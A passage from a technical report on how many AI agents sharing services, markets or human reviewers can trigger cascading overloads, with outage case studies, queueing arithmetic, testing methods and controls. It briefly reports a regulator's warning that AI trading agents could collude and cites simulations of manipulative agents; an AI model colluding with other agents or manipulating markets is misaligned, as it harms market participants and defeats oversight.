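In her speech that month, Breeden suggested investigating market-wide controls, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee took up the subject again in November. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee examined how agents might amplify volatility when they respond to similar information or interact across institutions. Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026) reports that one member, Jonathan Hall, also warned that agents could collude and threaten the supply of offers to buy and sell.

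In June 2026, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC chair 13 questions about correlated trading and herding by AI agents, according to Wang and Saxena. Two months earlier, US bank regulators had replaced their main guidance on the risks of financial models. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Agent Observability in Finance* that the new guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing fast.

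The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned of this risk in a 2024 report. According to Hansen and Lee, the board was concerned that widespread use of AI could lead market participants to rely on similar models and make markets more correlated. In June 2026 the board opened a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI.

Some rules already require the kinds of limits that worked in the simulation. The SEC requires brokers with direct access to markets to block orders that exceed set credit or capital limits. The EU requires firms that trade by algorithm to be able to cancel all their open orders at once. Ren and colleagues note that the EU's markets regulator also holds firms fully responsible for algorithms they obtain from others.

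Wang and Saxena found no comparable safeguards in the 15 published trading-agent designs they reviewed. No design described a way to halt trading without waiting for a language model. Seven of the projects had released code, but none of it enforced a loss limit outside the model or could place real orders. A firm that connected the code to a broker would have to add the limits itself.

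## How an overload spreads from one service to others

When an overloaded service fails, its clients often turn to other services that do the same job, and the extra load can make those fail too. Services that depend on the failed one may also stop working, even if their own load has not changed. Operators have published detailed accounts of several recent outages that spread in one or both of these ways.

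### When the survivors take over the load

Suppose k equal providers each run at utilization ρ, and when one fails, the others divide its traffic equally. Each survivor then has a utilization of

kρ/(k − 1),

which is below 1 only if ρ is below (k − 1)/k. For three providers, the limit is 67%. If they run at 70%, the first failure puts the other two at 105%, and if one of those fails, the last is at 210%. With ten providers the limit is 90%.

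Utilization just below the limit can still lead to an overload. If three providers run at 65% and one fails, the other two rise to 97.5%. Their spare capacity falls from 35% to 2.5%, so in the simplest queue model the average delay becomes 14 times as long. Clients with short timeouts would then start to retry, and even a small number of retries could use up the remaining capacity.

Having many providers helps only if a failed provider's traffic spreads across the others. If ten providers each run at 70% of capacity and every agent has the same second choice, the first failure pushes that second choice to 140%. Pandey and Singh saw a small version of this when 100 conversations switched to the same backup provider.

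An agent's conversation also takes more computation after it moves to a new provider, because that provider has none of the earlier text in its cache. On Huang and Liu's server, a mid-session call needed about 13 times as much prompt processing without the cache. The formula therefore gives a best case for model servers.

GitHub, a company that hosts software projects, had an outage of this kind on 6 August 2026. GitHub (2026) reported that a routine update to Actions, its service for running automated jobs, briefly reduced capacity at one site. Traffic shifted to the remaining sites, which were already near their limits and became overloaded. Engineers added capacity and held back incoming work. A bug then slowed the recovery by making the machines that run the jobs keep retrying ones that were no longer valid. The outage lasted 10 hours and 42 minutes.

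Moving traffic can also work well. On 27 August, an outside company had a problem with an AI model it supplied to GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, and at the peak more than half of requests to that model failed. Users who let Copilot choose the model noticed nothing, because Copilot sent their requests to a different one.

### Networks with a few large hubs

In 2002, the physicists Adilson Motter and Ying-Cheng Lai published a model of cascades in networks whose parts are not interchangeable. The load L on each node is the number of shortest routes that pass through it, and its capacity is

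C = (1 + α)L,

where α, the tolerance, is the spare capacity as a fraction of normal load. When a node fails, traffic takes the shortest routes that remain. Every node whose new load exceeds its capacity then fails too, the routes change again, and this repeats until no node is overloaded.

Three equal providers need a tolerance of 50% to survive one failure, but an unequal network can need far more. Suppose 100 routes pass through a hub and 20 through a smaller node, and either can take over the other's routes. With a tolerance of 50%, the hub can carry 150 routes and the smaller node 30. If the smaller node fails, the hub carries 120 and survives. If the hub fails, the smaller node would have to carry 120, four times its capacity, and would need a tolerance of 500% to survive.

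Motter and Lai found the same asymmetry in simulations of large networks with a few heavily loaded nodes. Removing one of those nodes could break up much of the network, while removing a random node rarely did much damage. The model is crude because real services usually slow down or refuse work before they fail completely. But it explains why adding the same percentage of spare capacity everywhere gives little protection against losing the largest provider.

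### When services depend on one another

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code. GitHub (2026) lists twelve internal systems that a pull request can touch, including file storage, search, permissions and databases. If a pull request needed all twelve, and each worked 99.9% of the time, independently of the others, pull requests would fail for more than eight hours a month, even though each system would be down for only about 43 minutes.

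A service can also lose capacity because another one slows down. On 20 August, a regional outage slowed the database in which GitHub stores the status of coding agents' tasks. A fixed number of processes wrote the updates, and they fell behind because each write took longer. For example, 100 processes could write 2,000 updates a second if each took 50 milliseconds, but only 1,000 if each took 100 milliseconds. If 1,200 updates arrived each second, the slower processes would build up a backlog. GitHub's agents finished their tasks, but for nearly ten hours users could see outdated results.

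How far failures spread depends on R, the average number of further failures that each one causes. If d services depend on each service, and each of them fails with probability p when that service fails, then R = dp. As with errors that spread between agents, a cascade can keep growing only if R is above 1 (the branching rule). If R is below 1, a cascade involves 1/(1 − R) failures on average. With 20 dependent services and a 4% chance that each fails, R is 0.8 and the average cascade involves five services. At 6%, R is 1.2 and a cascade can keep growing.

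Even when R is 1.2, about two thirds of cascades die out by chance while still small. An operator can therefore see several harmless failures in a system already past the threshold. R can also rise during a cascade, because each failure moves load to the surviving services and makes the next failure more likely. A cascade can therefore begin with R below 1 and push it above 1.

### When recovery causes the next overload

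Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 began when a policy change with blank fields entered the database behind Service Control, the software that checks requests against customers' quotas. Copies of the change reached every region within seconds, and Service Control kept crashing because it could not handle the blank fields. Willison (2025), a software developer, quoted this explanation from Google on his blog.

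Engineers found the cause within 10 minutes and finished bypassing the faulty check within 40, according to a copy of Google's report posted by Ventrata, a Google customer. Smaller regions then began to recover. But in the large us-central1 region, many copies of Service Control restarted together and overloaded the database they all needed. Cyber Security News reported that the software lacked the randomized waits between attempts that would have spread out the requests.

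Google ended this second overload by limiting how many copies could start and moving some of the load to other databases. According to BTW Media, the region remained impaired for up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google Cloud's *All incidents reported for Cloud Spanner* gives 2 hours and 54 minutes for the database service. Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025) reports 7 hours and 27 minutes until Google closed the incident.

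Amazon Web Services' *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes a longer outage at the company that October. Late on 19 October, two copies of a program that manages internet addresses interfered with each other and deleted every address for the DynamoDB database service in Northern Virginia. Engineers restored the addresses after about two and a half hours, but the outage lasted 14 and a half hours, so more than 80% of it came after the repair.

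Much of the delay came from EC2, the AWS service that rents out computers. Its management software holds a lease on each physical server and has to keep renewing it, which requires the DynamoDB database. Many leases expired while DynamoDB was unreachable. When DynamoDB came back, the software tried to renew them all, but the attempts took so long that they timed out and went back into the queue, which AWS calls "congestive collapse".

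AWS published no figures for this queue, but a simplified example shows how sharp the threshold can be. Suppose the software can renew 1,000 leases a minute, works on all expired leases at once and abandons any attempt after ten minutes. If 9,000 leases have expired, it renews them all in nine minutes. If 11,000 have expired, each attempt would need 11 minutes, so none succeeds. A test with only a few expired leases would not reveal the problem.

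Engineers had no established procedure for this situation. Nearly two hours after the database came back, they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the management machines, which emptied their queues. The software then renewed all the leases within 75 minutes.

By then the trouble had spread to the network settings that newly started computers needed, and clearing the backlog took another five hours. Automatic health checks, meant as a safeguard, tested some computers before their settings had arrived, wrongly marked them as faulty and took them out of service. This moved load onto the remaining computers and left some customers' applications with too little capacity until engineers turned off the automatic removal.

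Some dependencies also crossed regions. Redshift, a data analysis service, looked up user groups in Northern Virginia for customers everywhere, so one type of login failed worldwide for about an hour and a half.

### People as a shared resource

Many AI agents ask people for help or approval, and people can also handle only so many requests at once. A power cut in San Francisco showed what can happen when many agents ask at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses (Fortune, 2025), and many traffic lights went dark.

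Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. *Autonomously navigating the real world* (Waymo, 2025) states that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day. Their requests came so close together that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. Some stopped in the middle of intersections. Waymo did not say whether the congestion led to more requests, so its account doesn't establish a feedback loop.

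The episode ended when Waymo paused its service, told the cars to pull over and returned them to their depots in waves. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that Mayor Daniel Lurie had asked the company to remove the cars. Waymo announced the pause on Saturday night, and according to ABC7 News' *Videos show Waymo cars stuck at San Francisco intersections* (2025), service was back by 6 p.m. on Sunday. Waymo's account does not give the number of staff or the length of the delays.

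Suppose 500 cars share ten staff, who each take half a minute to answer a request, so the team can handle 20 requests a minute. Normally each car sends a request once every 100 minutes, so the team receives 5 a minute and hardly any car has to wait.

During a power cut, each car asks after 10 minutes of driving. Waiting cars send no new requests, so by the formula for closed load, the average time to get an answer is at least

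500/20 − 10 = 15 minutes.

By Little's law, 300 of the 500 cars are then stopped at any moment. A single car tested in the same blackout would get its answer in half a minute.

Waymo wrote that it had introduced these requests as a precaution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. It began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. In the example, long waits disappear if each car sends a request less often than about once every 25 minutes.

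The same arithmetic applies to people who approve agents' actions. A reviewer who needs three minutes per request has no time to spare once ten agents each ask twice an hour. But people can also clear a backlog by checking less carefully, so their overload may show up as mistakes instead of delays. In the Axios article *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, Walker (2026) writes that AI has sped up coding so much that code review has become a bottleneck, and overwhelmed reviewers may miss errors.

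### How far agents were to blame at GitHub

GitHub's outage on 17 August 2026 began when traffic hit a new peak. A networking component in one data center reached its limit, and the system did not add capacity because the scaling rule tracked a neighboring service's load instead. *Incident with GitHub.com* (2026), Pulsetic's copy of GitHub's status page, reports that four load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, ran out of capacity. This slowed the login checks that many GitHub services share, and about 20% of web and API requests failed at the peak.

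Slow replies then triggered a bug in VS Code, a code editor, that made it retry far too often. Requests for Copilot login tokens rose from 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000. Most of GitHub recovered after about three hours, when engineers paused the overloaded load balancers at the same time. To end the retries, they also made GitHub's own software retry less, rejected token requests and then gradually let traffic back in. The whole outage lasted 7 hours and 47 minutes.

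On 26 August, a burst of events pushed an already busy shared database past what GitHub called its "tipping point". Switching to a copy of the database helped only briefly, presumably because the copy received the same load. The outage ended after 2 hours and 50 minutes, once engineers had throttled incoming events and then slowly raised the limit.

GitHub says its capacity did not keep up with growth, which it attributes mainly to agents. In October 2025 it began expanding capacity tenfold, and by February 2026 it was planning for thirty times the scale it had then. GitHub's chief technology officer attributed the 17 August outage to a lack of capacity rather than a change to code or settings (Fedorov, 2026, *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead*), so the faulty scaling rule must already have been in place. Monthly commits (saved sets of code changes) had grown from 1.4 billion in April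 to 2.9 billion, according to company figures quoted in Engadget's *GitHub says commits have doubled in the last four months*.

Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of GitHub pull requests in September, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026). They drafted 110 million in September, about six times as many as in March. These figures imply that the total number of pull requests rose from about 108 million to at most 275 million, and that agents accounted for at least 55% of the increase. GitHub added 4 million processor cores over the year to keep up, according to Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code*.

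Outside counts also show many agents, but their link to the growth is less certain. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) found signs of an agent in 32.5% of the public pull requests it sampled. For an earlier period, Conffab's *damn claude, that's a lot of commits* (2026) reports that weekly public commits doubled between September 2025 and March 2026, although only about 5% of the March total was traceable to AI tools. Some AI-written commits are unmarked, so the true share was probably higher. GitHub itself reported 7.38 billion commits for September, more than double the monthly figure it gave in August, so the two figures are probably counts of different things and are hard to combine.

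Agents change the pattern of load as well as the amount. Amplifying found that agents open only 2.1% fewer pull requests on weekends than on weekdays, so operators have no quiet period for maintenance or clearing backlogs. GitHub also described the rise of very large repositories as a harder problem than the growing number of repositories.

Other GitHub failures in 2026 had little to do with agents. On 23 April, a software bug silently reversed earlier changes when GitHub combined pull requests, affecting 2,092 of them. Four days later, search failed under an overload that GitHub thought was probably an attack by a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. GitHub traced a February outage to a gap in monitoring data that caused its systems to apply security rules in the wrong place.

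In an article for Axios, Walker covered a different set of outages, in November 2026, and concluded that they were probably unconnected. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, and the Federal Aviation Administration blamed a flood of network traffic that destabilized old equipment. Microsoft said that a months-old bug, more traffic and less capacity had together overwhelmed its servers during recovery. Liz Fong-Jones of the software company Honeycomb told Axios that cascading failures had been happening for decades and had nothing to do with AI-written code.

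The website Downdetector received nearly 6 million US reports of problems in the week to 16 November, the most in a year. But there were only three major outages in the previous 30 days, compared with a typical five. Walker's sources thought AI played an indirect role, since companies are rushing to update old software now that models can find security flaws quickly, and these updates can cause outages.

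Axios and GitHub don't contradict each other, since GitHub was not among the November cases. A company can be short of capacity because of agents even if most outages elsewhere have other causes. The table separates three kinds of cause for the outages that operators described in detail:

| Outage | More load | Changed pattern of load | Ordinary fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud, June 2025 | none reported | restarts arrived together | software could not handle blank fields |
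| AWS, October 2025 | none reported | many leases needed renewal at once | two copies of a program interfered |
| Waymo, December 2025 | more cars than in early deployment | many cars asked for help at once | power cut |
| GitHub, 6 August 2026 | service already near its limit | traffic moved to other sites | update reduced capacity |
| GitHub, 17 August 2026 | new traffic peak | retries | wrong scaling rule and retry bug |
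| GitHub, 26 August 2026 | growth in automated jobs | burst of events | none reported |

Waymo was the only one of these operators to describe AI agents directly creating the harmful pattern. At GitHub, agents probably used up much of the spare capacity that would otherwise have hidden the faults. The 17 August outage required both the wrong scaling rule and the traffic peak. The rule did no visible damage until traffic reached the component's limit, and with a correct rule the same peak might have passed unnoticed. GitHub's reports don't give the share of that day's traffic that came from agents, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the peak would have occurred without them.

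### Agents that repair other systems

Some companies may soon let AI agents respond to outages before a person does. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, expects this to work in many cases but eventually to make a complicated outage worse. Engineers would then have to understand both the original fault and what the agents had done about it, possibly while the agents were still making changes. Hochstein gives no example of such an outage, but simpler automation has already made outages worse, as when AWS engineers had to turn off automation that was removing working equipment.

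Delayed feedback is one way a repair agent could cause an overload. Suppose an agent sees slow responses and starts ten more servers. It checks every minute and starts another ten if responses are still slow, but a new server takes five minutes to become useful, so the agent starts 50 before the first ten help. If the servers all read from the same database as they start, they can overload it as Google's restarting software did.

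Repair agents at different companies could also overload a backup service without communicating, by all switching to it when they detect the same provider's outage. They might switch faster than human engineers would, and they may be more likely to choose the same backup if they run on similar models.

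## How to test for a threshold before deployment

A team can look for a threshold in four steps. First, it measures how one agent uses the shared resource and how that agent reacts to delays, refusals and information that other agents also receive. Second, it puts these measurements into a model of many agents. Third, it uses the model to predict the load, number of agents or burst size at which the system would fail. Fourth, it tests the real system near that prediction, often at a smaller scale. With the model, the team doesn't have to load-test every combination of settings, which would take far too long.

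### Measuring one agent

To measure demand, a tester records how many calls a task takes, how long the agent pauses between them and how fast its prompts grow. To measure reactions, the tester can route the agent's calls to the server through a program that delays some and refuses others, then record whether the agent waits, repeats the call, rephrases it or abandons the task.

Testing how agents react to shared information takes more repetition, because the tester has to estimate the probability of each reaction. With 200 answers to the same prompt, the estimate is within about 7 percentage points at worst. The margin grows to about 33 points with only nine answers, as in Wang and Saxena's trading study.

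### Predicting the threshold

For services whose clients retry, Isaacs and colleagues narrow the search with a series of increasingly realistic and expensive tools:

| Tool | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Map of how the queue and retries tend to change | milliseconds |
| Calculation of average behavior | seconds |
| Simulation of individual requests | minutes |
| Emulation on real infrastructure, with pauses in place of real work | hours |
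| Stress test of the real service | hours or more |

In one example, a server can complete 10 requests a second and receives 5. Clients time out after 5 seconds and retry up to five times. The map showed that a queue of about 40 requests, with at least 30 more waiting to retry, would probably keep growing. In a simulation, arrivals rose to 15 a second for ten minutes. A server with room for 150 waiting requests never recovered, while one with room for 35 did. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so every client in it times out, but a full queue of 35 clears in 3.5 seconds.

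The emulator reproduced the failure, although retries made up a 20% larger share of requests than in the simulation. Isaacs and colleagues found that engineers who run services give these predictions little weight until a test on the real system confirms them. The method's scale is also limited, since they had simulated at most three interdependent services. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) sketches a simpler model that predicts whether a system has metastable states at all.

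Testing agents that influence one another requires a model of their decisions. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) replaced each language model with a formula fitted to a few hundred or a few thousand of its answers, then simulated populations of any size on a laptop. This works well when every agent reads the same figure, such as an inflation rate. The error then shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. When agents read different figures for their own communities or neighbors, some error remains however large N is, because the average of nonlinear responses differs from the response to the average figure. For one strongly nonlinear decision, whether to work, the predictions stopped improving at about 29 agents.

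### Choosing a load generator

A load generator, which is a program that imitates users, can hide an overload if it is closed, meaning that it waits for each reply before sending the next request. An open generator sends requests on a schedule instead. *The Cost of Garbage Collection for State Machine Replication* (2024) gives an example in which a server receives 100 requests a second, of which 96 take 1 millisecond each to process and four take 250. If the server handles them one at a time, each second's requests take 1.096 seconds, so the queue grows without limit. A closed generator with one user slows down to about 91 requests a second and measures a 95th-percentile response time of 1 millisecond. An open generator measures 250 milliseconds or more.

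*LLMRunner* (Upadhyaya and Mishra, 2026) provides both open and closed load generators for model servers. With the open generator, delays rose sharply above 53 requests a second for prompts and replies of about 128 tokens. With the closed generator, delays rose gradually as the number of simulated users grew from 32 to 80. The two tests used prompts of different lengths, so their results are not directly comparable.

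Agents on a model server create partly open load, which neither an open nor a closed generator matches. The generator should start new sessions on a schedule but wait for each reply within a session. A closed generator is still useful for measuring the part of the curve where an open system's queue would keep growing, and Valse and Jannesari used one for this purpose.

### Ramps

A slow ramp can reveal hysteresis. The tester raises the load in steps, waits at each step until the number of sessions settles, and then lowers the load through the same steps. The server in the earlier fluid example would fail when the load rose to about 10 arrivals a minute and recover only when it fell below 2.

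Ramping the load too fast can produce what looks like hysteresis, because work queued at one step is still there at the next. Repeating the ramp at half the speed helps to tell the two apart. The gap between the ramp-up and ramp-down results will shrink if leftover work caused it, but remain if the hysteresis is real.

A single ramp gives only one recovery point, but that point can depend on the size of the surge. Lu and colleagues simulated the same surge repeatedly, with a different arrival rate after it each time. After arrivals had quadrupled for ten minutes, servers without extra cache recovered at 10% of the rate that overloads a healthy server, but not at 20%. After a surge that only doubled arrivals, they stayed healthy at every rate tested, up to 90%.

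Automatic searches can also miss a threshold if their trials are too short. LLMRunner looks for the request rate that fills a chosen share of a server's cache memory. It doubles the rate until it overshoots, then narrows the range, which in one case took 14 trials of 30 seconds each. Trials that short work for memory use, which responds quickly, but a lasting collapse, or metastable failure, can take half an hour to develop. A failed trial can also leave the server degraded for the next one, so a search for metastable failures needs to reset the server before each trial.

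### Bursts

To test whether a burst does lasting harm, the tester adds one to normal load, watches for much longer than the burst lasted, and compares the result with a run that has the same ordinary arrivals but no burst. The normal load should lie in the range where two states are possible. Valse and Jannesari located that range by measuring the server's capacity with the cache off, its peak throughput with the cache on, and the highest arrival rate it could sustain for 50 minutes from an empty start. They then tested at loads one third and two thirds of the way across the range.

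Each burst size needs several runs because the outcome also depends on the sessions already open. In Huang and Liu's experiments, bursts of 11 and 13 extra sessions caused a collapse, while one of 17 did not. The result also depends on the model server. A two-minute burst disabled the cache in 4 of 10 runs on vLLM and in none of 4 on SGLang, but longer and larger bursts disabled SGLang's cache in all 6 runs. Other triggers are worth testing too. Emptying the cache and interrupting the calls in progress, as a restart would, caused a lasting collapse on vLLM in one of five runs.

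The tester should decide in advance what counts as a failure. Valse and Jannesari counted a server as failed only if its backlog grew at or above a minimum speed, and only 23 of the 30 servers that had lost all cache hits met that rule. Some failures don't appear as slow replies. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe one at a large gaming platform in which the number of active servers kept oscillating.

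### Similarity at a fixed number of agents

The tester can separate the effect of the agents' similarity from the effect of their number by keeping the number fixed and varying what they have in common, such as their model, prompt, information or starting time. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had large populations of agents recommend unfamiliar songs, with or without a running count of earlier recommendations. When the agents saw the counts, a few songs got far more recommendations than the others, for reasons that had little to do with their appeal.

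For a shared resource, the tester can estimate the correlation φ by rearranging the earlier formula for the variance of total demand. If the measured variance is V and independent agents would produce V₀, then

φ = (V/V₀ − 1)/(N − 1).

If 500 agents produce six times the variance of independent ones, φ is 5/499, or about 0.01.

### How many runs are enough

If a system fails with probability p in each independent run, it gets through n runs without failing with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, after n runs without a failure:

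p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 299 | 1% |

The runs have to be independent, and runs that replay the same arrivals are not.

Tests also have to be long. Huang and Liu first ran ten 30-minute tests without a burst, and the servers stayed healthy in all of them. In later 90-minute tests at a lower load, 2 of 12 servers collapsed without a burst, one after 25 minutes and the other after 30. Even a 1% chance of failure per 90 minutes would make a failure almost certain within a month of continuous operation.

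It takes far fewer runs to show that a burst is harmful. In all nine of Huang and Liu's pairs with differing outcomes, the run with the burst did worse. If the burst had no effect, the chance of all nine differing in the same direction would be 2 × (1/2)⁹, or 0.4%. A tester who can't do hundreds of runs at the expected load can therefore learn more by raising the load or the burst until the system fails, and measuring how far that point is from normal operation.

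### What a smaller test distorts

Chance matters more in a small system. If sessions arrive independently and 300 are open on average, the number open typically varies by about 6%, but with an average of 3 it varies by about 58%. A small test can therefore fail at a load that the full system would handle.

Other effects make a system look too safe in a small test. A weak correlation between agents barely shows in a small group, and some limits stay fixed however small the test is, so a few agents may not reach them. In *HiveMind* (2026), five agents sharing a simulated model provider all finished their tasks. With ten or more, 72–100% of the agents failed unless software coordinated their requests.

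The test also has to keep resources such as processor speed and cache size in proportion. When Valse and Jannesari moved to a faster processor with the same amount of cache, capacity without the cache rose 2.7-fold, but peak throughput rose only 1.6-fold. The vulnerable range extended to only 1.3 times the no-cache capacity, compared with 2.5 times after they doubled the cache. A test on a fast machine with a small cache could therefore miss most of the vulnerable range.

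Thresholds in agents' behavior can also depend on group size. *WolfSociety* (2026) simulated financial societies of six sizes and found that as the society grew, the number of manipulative agents needed for a collapse rose, but their share of the population fell. Applying the share from a small society to a large one would therefore make the large one seem safer than it is. *Indirect tipping* (2026) reports that in small groups, the number of committed agents needed to overturn a convention can vary substantially between runs, and that the required share stabilizes only above a certain group size.

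### A true transition or a steep curve

Testing at several group sizes can also show whether a sharp change is a true transition, in which the whole group switches together. If it is, average behavior changes more abruptly in larger groups. If the agents act independently, the change may still be steep, but it is equally steep at every size.

This comparison has to use average behavior, because pass-or-fail results get sharper as groups grow, even when agents are independent. If each agent independently answers yes with 55% probability, a majority says yes in 63% of groups of 11 but in 99.9% of groups of 1,001.

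Testing at several group sizes can still give misleading results. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, placed copies of a model on square grids, where each agent repeatedly answered yes or no after reading its four neighbors' answers. With the model phi4-mini, on grids of 100 to 576 agents, the fluctuations grew with size almost exactly as they would in a standard physical phase transition, even though the agents hardly responded to their neighbors. The model preferred one answer, and this preference faded quickly as the temperature rose. A tester should therefore also measure whether agents influence one another. *Microscopic dynamics of consensus formation in multi-agent LLM Naming Games* (2026) reports that its range of group sizes, roughly a factor of three, was too narrow to establish how behavior scales, and that doing so would take groups at least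 ten times larger.

### Early warnings

Near many thresholds, a system recovers more slowly from small disturbances, an effect called critical slowing down. In the fluid model, where the number of sessions changes at the rate λ − D(n), a few extra sessions disappear at a rate equal to the slope of D, which falls to zero at the peak of the curve. If the peak is rounded, recovery time doubles each time the gap between arrivals and peak throughput shrinks to a quarter of its size. Slow recovery also increases the variance of measurements and makes successive measurements more alike. An operator can observe both effects without disturbing the system.

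If the peak is a sharp corner, this warning does not appear. In the earlier example, completions rose in a straight line up to 50 sessions, so small disturbances would fade as fast at 9.9 arrivals a minute as at 3. But the burst needed to cause a collapse would shrink over that range from 70 extra sessions to one. A cache that works well until it is nearly full may behave similarly.

The evidence from other fields is mixed. *Early Warnings for Multistage Transitions in Dynamics on Networks* (2022) cites successes in predicting power grid failures and reversing algal blooms. *Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) points out that slowing down does not precede every sudden shift and sometimes occurs without one. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026) shows in theory that the signs may appear only very close to the threshold. The result in the title of *Critical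 slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) concerns the collapse of honey bee colonies.

Warning signs are also hard to interpret in markets. *Where does the criticality live?* (2026) examined seven waves of forced selling in cryptocurrency markets. The variable that showed slowing down differed from one event to another, and price variance rose before nearly all of them, whatever the type of crash. A sudden shock may also push a market past its threshold without a gradual approach. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) found cases in which one system gave a warning but the system it affected did not. Services that depend on one another may have the same problem.

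There is little evidence on AI agents. *Human Values Matter* (2026) found that successive population counts were more alike in two simulated communities of agents whose values the researchers had altered. This comparison between communities doesn't predict when one will collapse.

Ordinary monitoring can also miss an approaching threshold. On Lu and colleagues' server, utilization, queue length and memory use all looked healthy before the surge. Memory use can stay low while many agents wait for tools, even though their conversations will need the cache again. A better measure is the combined context of all open sessions divided by the size of the cache, which shows how close the server is to the threshold.

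### Test beds for many agents

Most test beds cover either the server or the agents' behavior. *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf* (2026) notes that benchmarks for agents lack an adjustable load generator, while those for model servers don't run real agent applications. XPerf is an attempt to combine the two. It can show how a server performs under agents' calls, but not whether agents in a market or on a road would copy one another.

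*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the social simulations AgentSociety, which has more than 10,000 agents in a simulated city, and OASIS, which can simulate up to a million agents on social media. OASIS reproduces herding and the spread of misinformation. But not every action in OASIS calls a model, and not every agent is always active, so testers can't use it to estimate the load a million real agents would create.

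*Emergence World* (2026) ran five simulated societies for 15 days, four with a single model each and one with a mixture. Long runs like these can reveal slow changes that short tests miss. But each condition had only one society, so differences between models could be due to chance.

Some collective results hardly depend on the language model. When simple rules replaced every model call in *WolfSociety*, the threshold still fell as the society grew, so that pattern probably comes from the simulated market. Itkin recommends first checking whether a result depends on the model. In one well-known simulated economy, a supposed success turned out to be an accounting identity that appeared whatever the agents did.

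### An example with 500 coding agents

Suppose a company wants 500 coding agents to share one model server. All numbers in this example are illustrative.

Tests of a single agent show that a task takes 20 calls, with 15 seconds between calls and 3 seconds for each reply, so a session lasts 6 minutes. The first prompt has 5,000 tokens and each later one has 1,000 more than the one before, so the average prompt has 14,500. Each agent starts a task every 100 minutes on average, so 500 agents start 5 sessions a minute. The server can process 10,000 prompt tokens a second, and its cache holds 600,000 tokens.

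| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions normally open | 5 × 6 | 30 |
| Average sessions that fit in the cache | 600,000/14,500 | 41 |
| Capacity with a working cache | 600,000 tokens a minute / 24,000 per session | 25 sessions a minute |
| Capacity without the cache | 600,000 tokens a minute / 290,000 per session | 2.1 sessions a minute |

With 500 agents, a burst could cause a lasting failure, because 5 sessions a minute is more than twice what the server could handle without its cache. Based on processing speed alone, the server would seem to have room for 2,500 agents.

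The size of that burst depends on when the cache fails. If it fails as soon as it is full, 11 extra sessions are enough, and ordinary variation would fill it about 2% of the time. If it fails when demand reaches 1.9 times its size, as on Lu and colleagues' server, the burst would need about 49 extra sessions. The company can't tell from the model whether 500 agents are safe, but it can measure the demand at which its cache fails.

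It borrows an identical server and replays recorded sessions. A tenth-scale test would have only three sessions open, too few to be informative. With the number of open sessions held constant, completions fall below 5 a minute once more than 60 are open, which predicts that about 30 extra sessions would cause a collapse. The company then runs ten matched pairs for each of three burst sizes:

| Extra sessions | Runs that stayed degraded |
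|---|---|
| 20 | 0 of 10 |
| 30 | 5 of 10 |
| 40 | 10 of 10 |

After ten runs with 20 extra sessions and no failures, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%, so the company runs 20 more pairs at that size. None fails, which lowers the upper limit to 9.5%.

Next, the company keeps the number of agents at 500 and varies how many start a task in the same minute. The server collapses when 40 do, so a schedule shared by 8% of the agents is enough to bring it down. Recorded sessions can't react to delays, so the company repeats the tests and adds the retries it saw when it slowed down a single agent's calls. With retries included, fewer than 40 agents starting in the same minute may be enough to cause a collapse.

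Finally, the company lowers the load on a collapsed server until the backlog shrinks, which happens below about 2.1 sessions a minute, or 207 agents. With fewer agents than that, no burst would cause a permanent failure as long as clients don't retry, but the company would be using only about 8% of the server's capacity with a working cache.

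## Which controls move or remove a threshold

A control can prevent a sudden failure by adding capacity, limiting the load, weakening a feedback loop, making agents less alike or changing what they ask for.

| What the control changes | Examples | Effect | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | more servers, larger caches | moves the threshold to a higher load | the service |
| Load | admission control, load shedding | keeps the load below the threshold | the service |
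| Feedback loop | retry budgets, backoff, circuit breakers | shrinks the range in which a failure sustains itself | mainly the agent's developer |
| Similarity | random choice, staggered timing, varied models | makes sudden peaks rarer | the developer, or a body that assigns work |
| Demand | prices, quotas, shorter replies | lowers or shifts what agents ask for | the service, or whoever owns the shared budget |

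Adding capacity raises the threshold but leaves the feedback loop intact. In the earlier retry example, a service can complete 300 requests a second and each client retries once, so a failure can sustain itself at any load between 150 and 300. Doubling the capacity moves this range to 300–600. A load of 280 is then safe, but if the load also doubles, the service is as vulnerable as before. Limiting retries shrinks the range. If clients may retry at most 10% of their requests, the load can grow only by a factor of 1.1 during a failure, and the range at the original capacity becomes 273–300. A service that also refuses new requests above 270 a second would stay below this range.

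### Token buckets

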